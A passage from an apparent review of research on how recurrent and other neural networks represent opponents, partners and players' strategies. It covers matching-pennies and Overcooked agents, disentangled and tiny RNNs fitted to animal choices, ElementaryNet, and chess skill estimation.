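The reset shows that activity along these axes matters for later play, but not that the agent uses it as information about the opponent. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) came closer to showing use with a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Linear probes recovered the agent's planned routes far better from its cell state than from the raw board. By altering the encoded plans, the researchers could make the agent form and carry out plans they had chosen, which random damage would be unlikely to do. The missing experiments for matching pennies should be feasible, because the analysis code is listed as a public repository (Ecosyste.ms, *MPRNNPublic*).

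### Where the network places new opponents

Ostrow and colleagues next tested how the agent handles opponents from the five classes it had never met. They let it play 50 rounds against an opponent, then fed it made-up choices and outcomes for three more rounds. Each round has two possible choices and two possible outcomes, so there are 64 possible three-round sequences. They averaged the final hidden state over all 64, which largely removed the effects of the last few rounds and gave one list of 128 numbers for each opponent.

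They then compared these lists using representational similarity analysis, calculating the correlation between the lists for every pair of opponents. Of the five new classes, only MP 1+2 and the softmax Q-learners were very similar to the training opponents. This is easy to explain for MP 1+2, because if the agent plays randomly enough, neither MP algorithm finds a bias and both choose at random, so nothing in the game distinguishes them. No other class was very similar to the pattern-based opponents.

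The researchers also measured straight-line distances between the lists, to test three ways in which the agent might handle a new opponent:

- In template matching, it reuses a strategy it learned for one particular training opponent. The new opponent's list should then be close to that opponent's.
- In interpolation, it treats the new opponent as a member of a familiar class with unfamiliar settings. To test for this, the researchers fitted the linear-combination formula to the new opponent's behaviour and measured the distance to the list for the opponent with those coefficients.
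- In extrapolation, it does something else, such as combining strategies or alternating between them. The researchers assigned an opponent to this group when both distances were large.

The researchers counted a distance of up to 1 as close. By comparison, the training opponents were on average 3.6 from the centre of all the lists. Of the 193 new opponents, 129 fell under template matching, 42 under extrapolation and 22 under interpolation. They chose the threshold by hand, but say their later results don't depend on its exact value.

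The large share for template matching suggests that many of the new opponents were similar to ones the network had trained against. However, with 310 training opponents, a new one may be close to one of them by chance. The distances between neighbouring training opponents would show how close two opponents must be to suggest that they use the same strategy. An average state also leaves out how the state changes from round to round, which matters for an opponent whose pattern the agent has to follow. *Beyond Geometry*, a later paper by Ostrow and others, makes the related point that two recurrent networks can perform the same computation with equivalent dynamics even if their states are arranged differently. In *InputDSA*, Huang and Rajan (2026) describe a method, developed with Ostrow, that also separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs. That could be useful here, because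 different opponents give the agent different sequences of wins and losses.

The extrapolation group was the most interesting because the network seemed to use its existing dimensions in new ways. The ten dimensions that captured 95 percent of the variance for training opponents also captured about 92 percent for new ones. But in the two largest dimensions, about half of the extrapolation states fell in sparse regions that held less than 5 percent of the training states. Their lists were also further from the centre, at 5.13 on average. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that the network recombines what it learned about several training opponents, but they call this tentative. Their method finds a flat space containing the states, but the states may lie on a curved surface within it. If the training states formed a ring, for example, a state in the middle would lie in the same plane but far from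 the ring. The group is also defined by exclusion, so it could include opponents for which the network has no coherent strategy.

### Learning from reward and learning from prediction

Ostrow and colleagues deliberately trained their agent to earn reward rather than to predict its opponent. Earlier models of how people understand others had mostly learned by watching. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, for example, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained a network to predict the behaviour of agents it only observed. An agent that takes part has to consider the consequences of its own actions, and training on reward makes it look ahead to later rounds. Ostrow and colleagues argue that this should shape the agent's representations and may make them more natural than a predictor's. They cite brain-imaging evidence consistent with models of learning by interaction, and suggest that the ability to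 predict others could develop from systems first used to interact with them.

The experiment doesn't test this argument, because the researchers trained no predictive network on the same games. Training on reward may also produce a less detailed picture of the opponent than training on prediction. A predictor has to distinguish an opponent who follows win-stay/lose-switch 60 percent of the time from one who follows it 70 percent of the time, but a player's best reply to both is to switch every round. The critic gives this agent some incentive to distinguish them because they yield different rewards, but none to distinguish opponents that call for the same reply and yield the same reward.

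*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) considers an agent that first classifies its opponent's level and then plays a ready-made best response to that level. Such an agent does not necessarily earn the highest reward, even if its classifier is accurate.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of learning in GRUs with 128 units. The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One kind of agent learned from reward by the actor-critic method. The other learned to predict upcoming choices, observations and rewards, then simulated 15 rounds ahead and favoured the choices with the highest predicted reward. Their opponents cooperated with random probabilities that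 depended on the previous round, and the agents received no labels identifying them. Both kinds of agent learned to infer which opponent they faced and approach the best response within a single game of 100 rounds. Learning from reward is therefore not the only way to train an agent that adapts to its opponent, although Weis and colleagues compared how the agents played, not how their hidden states represented the opponents.

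## Recurrent agents that track a partner's ability

The matching-pennies agent earned more by telling its opponents apart, so that experiment can't show whether a network also tracks another player when doing so brings no reward. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, using agents that cook together. They trained some agents that could benefit from knowing a partner's ability and others that had less to gain, then compared how well probes recovered that ability from each group.

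### Two cooks and two jobs

In the game Overcooked-AI, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn a reward for every soup they deliver. One job is to put ingredients into a pot, and the other is to serve, which means fetching a bowl, ladling the soup and delivering it. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained one of the cooks, a GRU with 128 hidden units, and paired it with partners that no longer learned. At each step the agent received a snapshot of the kitchen. It chose its own moves and could also choose which job the partner worked on. Early in training it also earned points for actions such as putting onions in the pot, but it was never rewarded for predicting or describing its partner.

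Partners differed in how fast they did each job. The researchers set this with a cooldown for each job, the number of steps a partner had to wait between actions. Each partner's two cooldowns came from 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. Since 2 and 3 are on both lists, 4 of the 25 test combinations could also occur in training. The agent itself always had a cooldown of 2.

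Suppose a soup takes ten actions to prepare and ten to serve. The agent acts on every third step. Its partner has a cooldown of 1 for preparing and 9 for serving, so it can prepare on every second step or serve on every tenth. If the partner prepares and the agent serves, they can deliver a soup every 30 steps. If the partner serves, the agent has to do all the preparing and help with the serving, and they deliver a soup about every 46 steps. A single snapshot doesn't show the partner's speeds, so the agent can choose the better assignment only if it remembers how quickly the partner has been working.

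The researchers trained three other agents for comparison: a feed-forward network, which has no memory; a GRU trained with only one partner; and a GRU trained with the full range of partners but unable to assign their jobs. Across five kitchens, the main agent earned more than the memoryless agent and the agent trained with one partner. It also assigned jobs better than they did, as the share of time a partner spent preparing correlated more closely with how much faster that partner was at preparing.

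### What the probes recovered

Mon-Williams and colleagues recorded the hidden states of the three GRU agents in games with 46 partners, 20 games per partner in each kitchen. They averaged the hidden state from the start of a game up to step t and trained linear probes on this average to predict the partner's speed at one of the jobs. They used 16 of the 20 games with each partner for training and the other four for testing, so the probes were tested on new games but not on new partners.

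At the start of a game, the probes did no better than a probe trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose for all three agents. It was highest for the main agent, lower for the agent trained with one partner, and lowest for the agent without influence over its partner. The paper plots these accuracies as curves but gives no numbers.

The rise within a game is weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because averaging the hidden state over many steps can itself accumulate information about the partner. Suppose one hidden number is 1 whenever the partner has just acted and 0 otherwise. Its value at any single step reveals very little about the partner's speed. But its average over a long game is about 0.5 for a partner who acts on every second step and 0.1 for one who acts on every tenth, so a linear probe could easily tell them apart even though the network had stored nothing about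 earlier steps. Probing the hidden state at a single late step would avoid this problem, as would a comparison with averaged activity from the memoryless agent.

An untrained GRU would also be a much harder baseline to beat than random numbers. In one memory task in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), a probe on an untrained network identified the cue the agent had to remember with a score between 0.94 and 1. The agent trained with one partner partly makes up for the lack of an untrained baseline. It had no reason to distinguish partners, but the probes still recovered some information about their speed from its hidden state. At least that much information probably comes from the kitchen observations and the GRU's ordinary memory, so the main agent's lead over this agent is more informative than its lead over random numbers.

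### Visible information that did not pay

The agent without influence trained with the full range of partners, and the researchers switched its partner's job halfway through so that it could observe both speeds. Probes still recovered less from its hidden state than from that of an agent that had trained with only one partner. Memory and varied partners were evidently not enough to produce a detailed record of ability.

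A partner's speed matters even to an agent that can't assign jobs, because a slow server needs help. But that agent can see finished soup waiting in the pot and serve it without remembering anything about the partner. An agent that assigns jobs has to compare the partner's present work with how the partner would do at the other job, which it can't see in the kitchen at that moment. Influence probably matters here because it makes the best action depend on something the agent can't currently see. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a loosely related result, that an agent needs a model of how its actions change the world for goals with several steps, but can act optimally without one if it looks only one step ahead.

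An agent can also learn to discard information. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate future reward in tasks such as a maze where a sign at the entrance shows which way to turn at the far end. They then gave the agent noisy readings of variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. During training, a GRU's hidden state gained information about the variables that mattered and lost information about the others. This could explain why the agent without influence came last. It met partners of many speeds and may have learned to filter out the differences, which an agent with one constant partner did not have to do.

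The comparison by Lambrechts and colleagues is cleaner because both kinds of variable were visible to the same network in the same games. The agents in the kitchen had different experiences. Before the halfway switch, the partner of the agent without influence had worked at only one job, so no probe could have recovered the partner's speed at the other, whereas the main agent chose which job to watch.

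The main agent's hidden state must also contain the information that determines which job it assigns next, and it tends to assign partners to the job they do faster. A probe could therefore recover some information about a partner's speeds just by decoding the assignment. Ostrow and colleagues guarded against a similar problem in matching pennies. In the kitchen, the simplest way to correct for the networks' different experience would be to run all three on the same recorded games and probe them again.

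Another result supports the idea that agents learn to track a partner's ability because doing so improves their performance. Mon-Williams and colleagues mention that when they made the agent faster, training led to a policy that ignored the partner's properties. A fast cook can do most of the work alone, so a bad assignment of tasks hurts its performance less.

The other result comes from *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025), in which four agents each choose an action, predict the others' actions, and share a reward for accurate predictions. When all four learned together, they settled on habits that made them easy to predict. Recurrent agents earned 9.97 on average, and even those that received no observations earned 8.94. The agents' actions depended little on their hidden states. When unfamiliar partners that followed fixed rules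 replaced two of the four, the recurrent agents' reward fell to 4.80.

Tessera and colleagues then trained new agents alongside two partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point, so each agent had to work out where in the cycle its partners were. The recurrent agents learned to do this, and the memoryless ones did worse. The statistical dependence between hidden state and action also rose considerably. The architecture had not changed, so the increase must have come from the task's demands.

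### A partner who changes and a partner out of sight

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner in the middle of a game. They trained a new agent on 600-step games, half of which included a change of partner between steps 180 and 420. In the tests, the partner was always fast at preparing and slow at serving until step 300, and the reverse afterwards. Soup production dropped at the change and then recovered in all three kitchens tested. The agent mostly assigned the partner to preparing before the change and to serving after it. On a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, the average state moved from the region typical of partners fast at preparing to the one typical of partners fast at serving.

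The agent's record of its partner is therefore not fixed by the first few minutes of a game, and its behaviour changes along with its hidden state. Unlike Stepanik's LSTM, this agent had met such changes in training and could learn to expect them. But it may not have tracked the partner's speed at each job. It could have simply given the partner the other job whenever soup production fell, a rule that always works if the new partner's strengths are the reverse of the old one's. A better test would be a partner who becomes slower at both jobs but remains faster at preparing than at serving. An agent that remembered both speeds would try the partner at serving, find that this was worse and return it to preparing, while an agent with the simpler rule would keep switching.

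A third experiment took away the agent's view of its partner. These "blind" agents received only their own position, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. Their partners only prepared ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random, which in the tests was 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 or 100 percent of the time. Agents trained with a range of partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a memoryless agent.

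The idea of using blind agents came from *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023), in which agents learned to find their way through unfamiliar houses using only a sense of their own movement. A blind cook can't see whether the pot is full, and has to remember whether its partner has been any help. The blind cooks learned to work with very different partners from the consequences of their own actions, such as whether they ended up holding a soup. They also couldn't assign their partners a job, so if they did track competence, control over the partner's job can't be the only condition that makes tracking it worthwhile.

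Mon-Williams and colleagues report no probe results for the blind agents, so the only evidence for their claim that these agents formed an internal model of the partner is the scores. The memoryless agent's low score is weak evidence about partner modelling, because a blind agent without memory can hardly keep track of its own cooking. The agent trained with one partner is a fairer comparison, but an agent could beat it with a single routine that works tolerably with everyone. The test partners were all either very competent or nearly random, so the agents needed to distinguish at most two kinds.

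### From training conditions to use

None of these experiments altered the hidden state directly. The evidence that the agents use the information the probes decoded comes from their behaviour and from comparing training conditions.

The behaviour is good evidence that the main agent uses some information about ability. It assigned jobs according to its partner's speeds, which no single snapshot shows, so the information must have reached its actions through the hidden state. That information might have been cruder than speed, such as how well the current assignment was going, and the probes might have detected something other than what the agent used.

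The training comparison also suggests, indirectly, that the network uses speed to assign jobs. Reward can strengthen a representation only through its effect on the network's outputs, so if control over the partner's job makes speed easier to decode, a natural explanation is that the network learned to use speed. But the agents also differed in their experiences. The researchers also kept only the best of five training runs for each policy in each kitchen, so some of the difference between conditions could be due to chance differences between individual networks.

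*Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent? (Part 1)*, a blog post by Calvin Cao about a small project, shows why direct tests are still necessary. Two agents cross a grid through one of three corridors, and neither is told the other's goal. A linear probe on one agent's cell state predicted the other's corridor no better than chance at the start, but reached an F1 score of 0.903 (where 1 is perfect) by step five. Cao then added the probe's weights to the cell state. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the next action but didn't change the agent's longer-term behaviour, and the shift was larger than that from a random direction for only one corridor. Cao suspects that the probe found a direction that the policy doesn't use.

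Wijmans and colleagues ran a more successful direct test. After a blind agent travelled from one point to another, they copied its memory into a second agent and gave that agent the same journey. The second agent did much better than it would have without the copied memory, and took shortcuts past the first agent's detours. Mon-Williams and colleagues suggest a similar experiment for future work, in which an agent starts a game with the hidden state from an earlier game with the same partner.

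An improvement after such a transplant could come from other information in the hidden state, such as the kitchen layout. A mismatched transplant would better test whether the agent uses its record of the partner's ability. If the hidden state came from a game with a fast server and the new partner was fast at preparing, an agent that used the record would start by assigning the partner to serving and would produce fewer soups until it corrected the mistake.

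### When an opponent's level pays a predictor

Stepanik's LSTM resembled the agent without influence, because it couldn't affect the games it received. But its training rewarded accurate predictions, so an opponent's level was worth knowing whenever different levels predicted different throws. Suppose that an opponent is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 2, and makes the throw its level predicts 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent. Training commonly penalises a network by the average of

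$$-\log_2 p$$

where p is the probability it gave to the actual throw. The best predictor that doesn't know the level gives 47.5 percent to each of the two likely throws and has an average penalty of 1.24 bits. A predictor that knows the level has a penalty of 0.57 bits. When two levels predict the same throw, telling them apart helps only with later throws.

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) show in *Beliefs in feedback* that training a network only to predict can lead it to represent other players and use those representations. They trained transformers on sequences produced by two simple machines that have hidden states and respond to each other's output. Linear probes recovered a separate belief about each machine's state, with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one machine with a belief from a different sequence, which moved the network's prediction about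 98 percent of the way to the one the new belief implied. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave predictions in between. Some other processes resisted this kind of steering, so it might not work on a network's belief about an opponent's level of reasoning.

Keeping the beliefs separate also saves space. If two rock-paper-scissors players can each be at one of four levels, and their levels are independent at the start, a joint belief about both levels takes 15 numbers, while two separate beliefs take only 6. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that beliefs that start out independent stay independent as the players interact.

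A predictor may still use a substitute for the opponent's level, just as a cook can respond to waiting soup without remembering who was slow. If a few recent throws are enough to predict the next one, training gives the network little reason to represent the level in a more general form. A researcher could measure how much the prediction task contributes by training a second LSTM on the same games to report something unrelated to level, such as who won the previous round. Like the agent without influence, this network would receive information about the level but gain nothing by using it. If a probe recovered the level equally well from both networks, the need to predict throws would not explain why the level was represented.

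## Networks built so that their strategy can be read

Researchers can restrict a network so that it holds only a few variables, then work out what each one tracks. They don't have to name the variables in advance, whereas using a probe means choosing a variable, such as an opponent's level, and searching for it in a network that may not store it in a simple form. Stepanik, for instance, found no single LSTM unit that seemed to represent the level. Most of the restricted networks learn to imitate the choices of a particular animal or person, and the strategy researchers read from them is a hypothesis about how that player chooses.

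### One update rule for each variable

In an ordinary GRU or LSTM, the new value of every hidden unit can depend on the old values of all the others. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, designed a recurrent network, the disRNN, in which each variable has a small update network of its own. For variable i, the update network produces a target u and a weight w, and the variable moves part of the way towards the target:

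$$z^i_t = (1 - w^i_t)\,\tilde z^i_{t-1} + w^i_t\,u^i_t$$

The tilde marks a value that has passed through an information bottleneck, which multiplies it by a learned number m and adds random noise with a learned variance σ. Every variable has a bottleneck, and so does every input to every update network, including the last choice, the last outcome and the other variables. Training minimises the prediction error plus a charge for each bottleneck:

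$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{prediction}} + \beta \sum_b \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathcal N(m_b x_{b,t},\,\sigma_b)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,1)\bigr)$$

Here x is the value that enters bottleneck b, and the last term measures how far the bottleneck's output is from pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. If m is 0 and σ is 1, the output is pure noise, so the bottleneck is closed and the term is 0. If m is 1 and σ is 0.01, a value of 0.5 gets through almost intact and the term is 1.93. With β at 0.01, that adds about 0.02 to the loss in each round, so keeping the bottleneck this far open reduces the total loss only if the information lowers the prediction loss by more than that.

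The penalty on stored information makes it more likely that a variable the network encodes is one it also uses. If a network stored an opponent's level but never used it, the storage would add to the penalty in every round without improving performance, so training would tend to close the bottleneck. An ordinary LSTM can store an unused variable without any such penalty.

Miller and colleagues first tested the disRNN on artificial players whose strategies they knew. The players repeatedly chose between two options whose chances of reward drifted over time. One player was a Q-learner, which keeps a running average of reward for each option and updates only the average for the option it just chose. The other kept a single average of reward across both options and used it to adjust a preference between them. The researchers trained a disRNN with five variables on each player's choices. In both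 cases, three of the variables closed, and the other two closely followed the player's real variables and had the right inputs.

Miller and colleagues tried nine values of β on these two players and on a third that accumulated evidence. When β was too high, the networks were simpler than the real player and predicted its choices less well. When β was too low, they had extra connections or variables but usually still predicted well, so accuracy alone did not identify the right structure. Their rule is to use the largest β that still gives good predictions, and it worked for all three players.

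Results from real animals are harder to judge because nobody knows the animals' true strategies. For one rat, a β of 0.03 gave a single variable that mixed seeking reward with repeating past choices. At 0.01 the network added a slower variable for repetition alone, and at 0.003 it added a third, very slow variable that changed how the other two updated. Across 20 rats, networks with a β of 0.003 predicted choices about as well as the best hand-built model, and those with a β of 0.001 did about as well as tuned LSTMs. Networks can therefore be readable without losing much accuracy, but the number of variables in the inferred strategy depends partly on the β that the researcher chooses.

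### Monkeys playing matching pennies

In *Discovering cognitive models in a competitive mixed-strategy game*, Liu, Miller and Seo (2024) fitted disRNNs to three monkeys playing matching pennies. A monkey looked left or right and received juice if the computer had chosen the same side. The computer searched for patterns in the monkey's recent choices and rewards and exploited them, much like the MP opponents that Ostrow and colleagues used.

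The researchers then let the fitted networks play against the same computer algorithm. The networks reproduced the way each monkey's choices depended on earlier rounds better than a Q-learning model with forgetting did. For one monkey, the network used four variables:

| Variable | What it tracks | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The side the monkey has been choosing | Slowly, over many rounds |
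| 2 | The side the computer has been choosing | Slowly, over many rounds |
| 3 | The monkey's current run of repeated choices | Quickly, and back towards zero after a switch |
| 4 | A push to change sides after a run, stronger if the last choice went unrewarded | Quickly |

The network received only the monkey's choices and rewards, which together determine the computer's choices. Liu and colleagues describe the first two variables as long-term heuristics that save effort. The other two disrupt the patterns those heuristics create, which the computer would otherwise exploit.

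The variables correspond quite well to levels of reasoning, though Liu and colleagues don't discuss levels. A monkey that repeats its own usual side plays at level 0, and one that chooses the computer's usual side plays at level 1. An opponent that has noticed a run of lefts will choose right, so a level-2 matcher will switch to right too. Variable 4 encourages this switch, but the monkey could have learned that long runs stop being rewarded without reasoning about the computer. A player can therefore mix moves that fit three different levels without keeping a variable for level.

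This interpretation covers only one animal, and Liu and colleagues still planned to test it by altering the variables. This is simple in a disRNN, because a researcher can set one variable to zero and run the network again. The test would show what the variable does in the network, but testing the monkey's own strategy requires evidence from outside the model.

Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, looked for such evidence in the brain. They trained a disRNN on mice's choices, froze it, and trained a second network to predict a dopamine signal from the disRNN's variables and the latest choice and reward. The second network's squared error was 1.66, compared with 1.67 for a Q-learning model fitted to dopamine alone and 2.22 for a baseline that used only the average signal after rewarded and unrewarded choices. The second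 network used the same variables that predicted choices, which they take as a sign that behaviour and dopamine share them. However, the variables that the disRNN had closed during training probably carried very little information, so the second network had few others to use.

### Networks with one to four units

A simpler restriction is to make an ordinary network very small. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Li, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted GRUs to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. One or two units were enough to predict most animals' choices in the two simpler animal tasks, and one to four were enough in the third. More units didn't help and sometimes made predictions worse. A tiny GRU also predicted choices better than every standard model with the same number of changing variables, although it had far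 more fixed parameters (about 40 to 80 for one or two units, compared with 2 to 10 for the standard models). For people, whose tasks were more complicated, the best networks had 5 to 20 units.

Li and colleagues read these networks by plotting how their state changes. With two options, the state of a one-unit network amounts to its current preference, which they write as

$$L_t = \ln\frac{P_t(A_1)}{P_t(A_2)}, \qquad \Delta L_t = L_{t+1} - L_t$$

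A phase portrait plots the change ΔL against L, with a separate curve for each combination of choice and outcome. Where a curve crosses zero, repeating that choice and outcome leaves the preference unchanged. The crossing point is stable if nearby preferences move towards it.

The ideal observers of Ben's throws give a simple example of how the portrait can show, without a probe, whether an observer locks in. Here L is the log odds of level 2 over level 0. If the observer assumes that Ben's level never changes, each throw that fits level 2 adds 2.89 to L, whatever the value of L. The curve is a flat line above zero, so L grows without limit and the observer locks in. If the observer allows a 2 percent chance of a switch before each round, the same throw adds less as L rises, and L settles at about 6.7.

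One of the real tasks was reversal learning, in which one of two options is rewarded more often and the better option changes without warning. A Bayesian observer treats a missing reward as evidence for the other option, and its preference can settle only on one of the two. In a standard reward-learning model, missing rewards instead pull the preference towards indifference. The one-unit network fitted to a monkey behaved more like the reward-learning model. Its curves also bent in ways that no standard model predicted, so the monkey's learning speed seemed to depend on the strength of its existing preference.

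For the two-unit network, the researchers drew arrows on a plane to show where each state goes next. After an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen option drifted towards the value of the other option, not towards zero as they had expected. To test this, they added the rule to an ordinary reward-learning model, which then predicted the monkey's choices better than versions with conventional forgetting and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is good evidence that the pattern is in the monkey's choices, because the rule also improved a model with a very different structure.

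The same plots work on larger networks trained to earn rewards. Li and colleagues applied them to an agent in a task where each choice usually leads to a particular second stage. Earlier researchers had concluded that such agents plan with a model of the task. The agent's plot looked more like that of a Bayesian observer tracking a single belief, but the same preference could change in several ways, whereas exact Bayesian updating would allow only one. The agent's update also depended on details of the history that an ideal observer would ignore.

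Tiny networks need between 500 and 3,000 choices from each subject before they beat the standard models. Li and colleagues reduced this requirement by training a large network on all the subjects, then training a tiny one to match the large network's predicted probabilities for a single subject. For one mouse, 350 choices were then enough. Their human participants made 150 to 200 choices each, fewer than the 240 rounds that each person played in the games Stepanik used.

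### How far the constraint shapes the reading

The units of a small network are not always readable. Miller and colleagues fitted two-unit GRUs to their artificial players, and the units often matched the Q-learner's two values. But for the player with a single average and a preference, each unit's update depended on both units and both inputs, even though the network had the right number of units. A phase portrait of the preference avoids part of this problem because it plots the network's output, but with more units the researcher must again choose which directions to plot.

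Constraining a network can also hide part of a player's strategy. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* points out that single past events can have a disproportionate effect on choices, which suggests that memory holds more than a few running averages. A network with room for only two averages might still predict such a player fairly well, and a researcher who read it would find only those two. Comparing its accuracy with a larger network's can reveal that something is missing, but only if the missing part affects choices often enough to change the accuracy.

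The readable programs that Wang and colleagues found for rock-paper-scissors have the same trade-off. They measured a program's simplicity by the number and variety of its operations, and read the simplest program whose predictive score was within 0.005 of the best. For people and for all four language models, this program's model of the opponent left out the possibility that the opponent was tracking the player, so they classified both the people and the models as level-1 players.

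A program for a level-2 player would need extra code to model an opponent who models the player, so the preference for simple code makes the search less likely to find one. However, the players' results give the classification some independent support. Some of the bots adapted to the player as a level-1 player does, and a level-2 player could have beaten them, but people and language models mostly won less often against these bots than against bots with fixed rules. Searching for programs also doesn't always lead to fewer variables. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports that programs found this way often added variables to those in earlier models or used different ones.

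### Strategic reasoning inside a "level-0" network

Researchers can build levels of reasoning into the model and train only the parts they can't specify, instead of discovering the variables. GameNet, which predicts from the payoffs how people play one-off games, has one neural network for level-0 play and further layers for the higher levels. Its developers found that it predicted best without the higher levels, as if nobody reasoned strategically. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2026) showed that the "level-0" network can reason strategically by itself, so this result doesn't show that people play without reasoning strategically.

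Their proof gives weights with which it does so. In this invented game, the row player's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 1 | 1, 4 |
| Bottom | 0, 3 | 2, 0 |

The network first finds the column player's highest payoff for each move, which is 3 for left and 4 for right. It keeps the right column because 4 is larger, and sets the row player's payoffs in the left column to zero. It then applies softmax to the row player's remaining payoffs, 1 and 2, and predicts bottom with a probability of 73 percent. Although this play is labeled level-0, it is strategic, because it is a noisy best response to an opponent who goes for the highest payoff.

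ElementaryNet prevents this by first combining the two payoffs in each cell into one number:

$$\varphi(x, y) = \theta_x x + \theta_y y$$

Here x is the player's own payoff, y is the opponent's, and training sets the two weights. If both weights are 1, the payoffs (3, 1) and (0, 4) both become 4, and no later layer can separate them. A strategic player needs the payoffs separately because it uses y to predict the opponent and x to choose a response. ElementaryNet can use several such combinations, but each goes to a separate network, and the model only averages the networks' final predictions. D'Eon and colleagues prove that no such model can represent a noisy best response to any opponent who reliably prefers a clearly dominant move.

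The comparison used 26,553 choices in 366 games. With higher levels added on top, the best versions of ElementaryNet and GameNet had statistically indistinguishable errors. Without the higher levels, ElementaryNet did worse than even a simple model in which level-0 players choose at random and higher levels respond to them. The restriction therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, and showed that the higher levels matter a great deal, contrary to the earlier conclusion.

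The share of people who play at each level is less certain. With ElementaryNet as the level-0 model, the fitted share of level-0 players was over 70 percent, compared with 33 percent when level-0 players were assumed to choose at random. The estimate from the same choices therefore depends heavily on what the researchers allow a level-0 player to do. Models with a maximum level of 1, 2 or 3 also had similar errors, so these data don't show how deeply people reason. The networks that turn the combined payoffs into predictions are still opaque.

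This architecture would not help with rock-paper-scissors or matching pennies. Both games are zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss, so y is always −x. The proof covers games in general, but in zero-sum games a network that received only the player's own payoffs could still calculate the opponent's and respond to them. d'Eon and colleagues also note that repeated games would need a new definition of non-strategic play.

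### Reading a known policy from the weights

A reading of an animal's strategy, or even an ordinary trained network's, is hard to check because the true strategy is unknown. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) avoids this problem by using networks that carry out known policies in repeated two-action games. Each policy is a finite-state machine that has a fixed action for each state and updates its state after each of the opponent's actions. Tit-for-tat, for example, has one state for cooperating and one for defecting, and the opponent's last action determines the next state.

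The networks have 32 recurrent units and 1,218 weights. Crayton made three kinds. A compiler wrote the weights of the first kind directly, leaving the machine's structure visible in them. For the second kind, Crayton disguised the structure by reordering the units, adding extra ones and rescaling the weights. In networks of this type, doubling all the weights into a unit and halving those out of it does not change the behaviour. The third kind learned the policy from examples by ordinary training.

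A language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then received the weights as text and had to write down the machine without running any code. Crayton checked each answer against the network on every sequence of up to ten opponent actions. The model was right in 62 of 66 attempts, and in 61 of these its machine was identical to the smallest correct one except for the numbering of the states. On the six machines available in all three forms, it succeeded in 16 of 18 attempts with the compiled weights and in all 18 with both the disguised and the trained weights. Its success therefore didn't depend on recognising the compiler's style. Training had failed to reproduce the two largest machines exactly, so the trained networks covered only the simpler machines.

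The network also uses the recovered states. It must distinguish between any two states of the smallest machine, as with causal states, because they lead to different actions after some sequence of opponent moves.

The exact check also caught a wrong answer that used 36 states to describe a two-state policy and matched the network for only two rounds. A researcher who compared only the first few moves might have accepted it.

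A simple search also recovered these policies without reading the weights. Given only the number of states and the network's actions, it found one of 8 machines after four queries and all 8 after 256. Understanding the weights well enough to change them was much harder than reading them. When Crayton altered one state's action in a good policy, which requires changing two weights, the language model restored the best possible play in only 4 of 18 attempts.

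Stepanik's LSTM would be harder to read. With 50 units and nine inputs per round, it has about 12,000 weights, ten times as many, and it produces probabilities instead of a fixed action for each state. A researcher could still validate a reading method the same way, by training LSTMs to imitate programmed level-k players and checking whether the method recovers the players' rules.

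## Chess models that estimate a player's skill

Chess skill, like level of reasoning, is a latent strategic variable, but it is harder to define because no rule determines what a player of a given strength will do in a given position. However, chess websites publish millions of games with the players' ratings, so researchers have plenty of labels for training probes.

In the Elo rating system, the difference d between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

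$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76 percent. *Maia-2* (2024), which introduced a model that predicts human moves, notes that some players on the same website are 2,600 points apart, 13 times that gap.

Even simple statistics on the moves reveal something about skill. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) uses a separate model for each skill group, which predicts a move from the few moves before it. To classify a new game, it adds up how surprising each model finds the moves and picks the group with the lowest total:

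$$S_g = -\sum_t \log_2 P_g(m_t \mid \text{recent moves})$$

If the groups are equally common, this group is also the most probable under Bayes' rule, given those models. If one model uses 0.1 fewer bits per move than another, the difference after 30 moves is 3 bits, or odds of 8 to 1. Moves are therefore evidence of skill, and a network that learns to predict them can predict better by using that evidence.

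### Ratings the network never received

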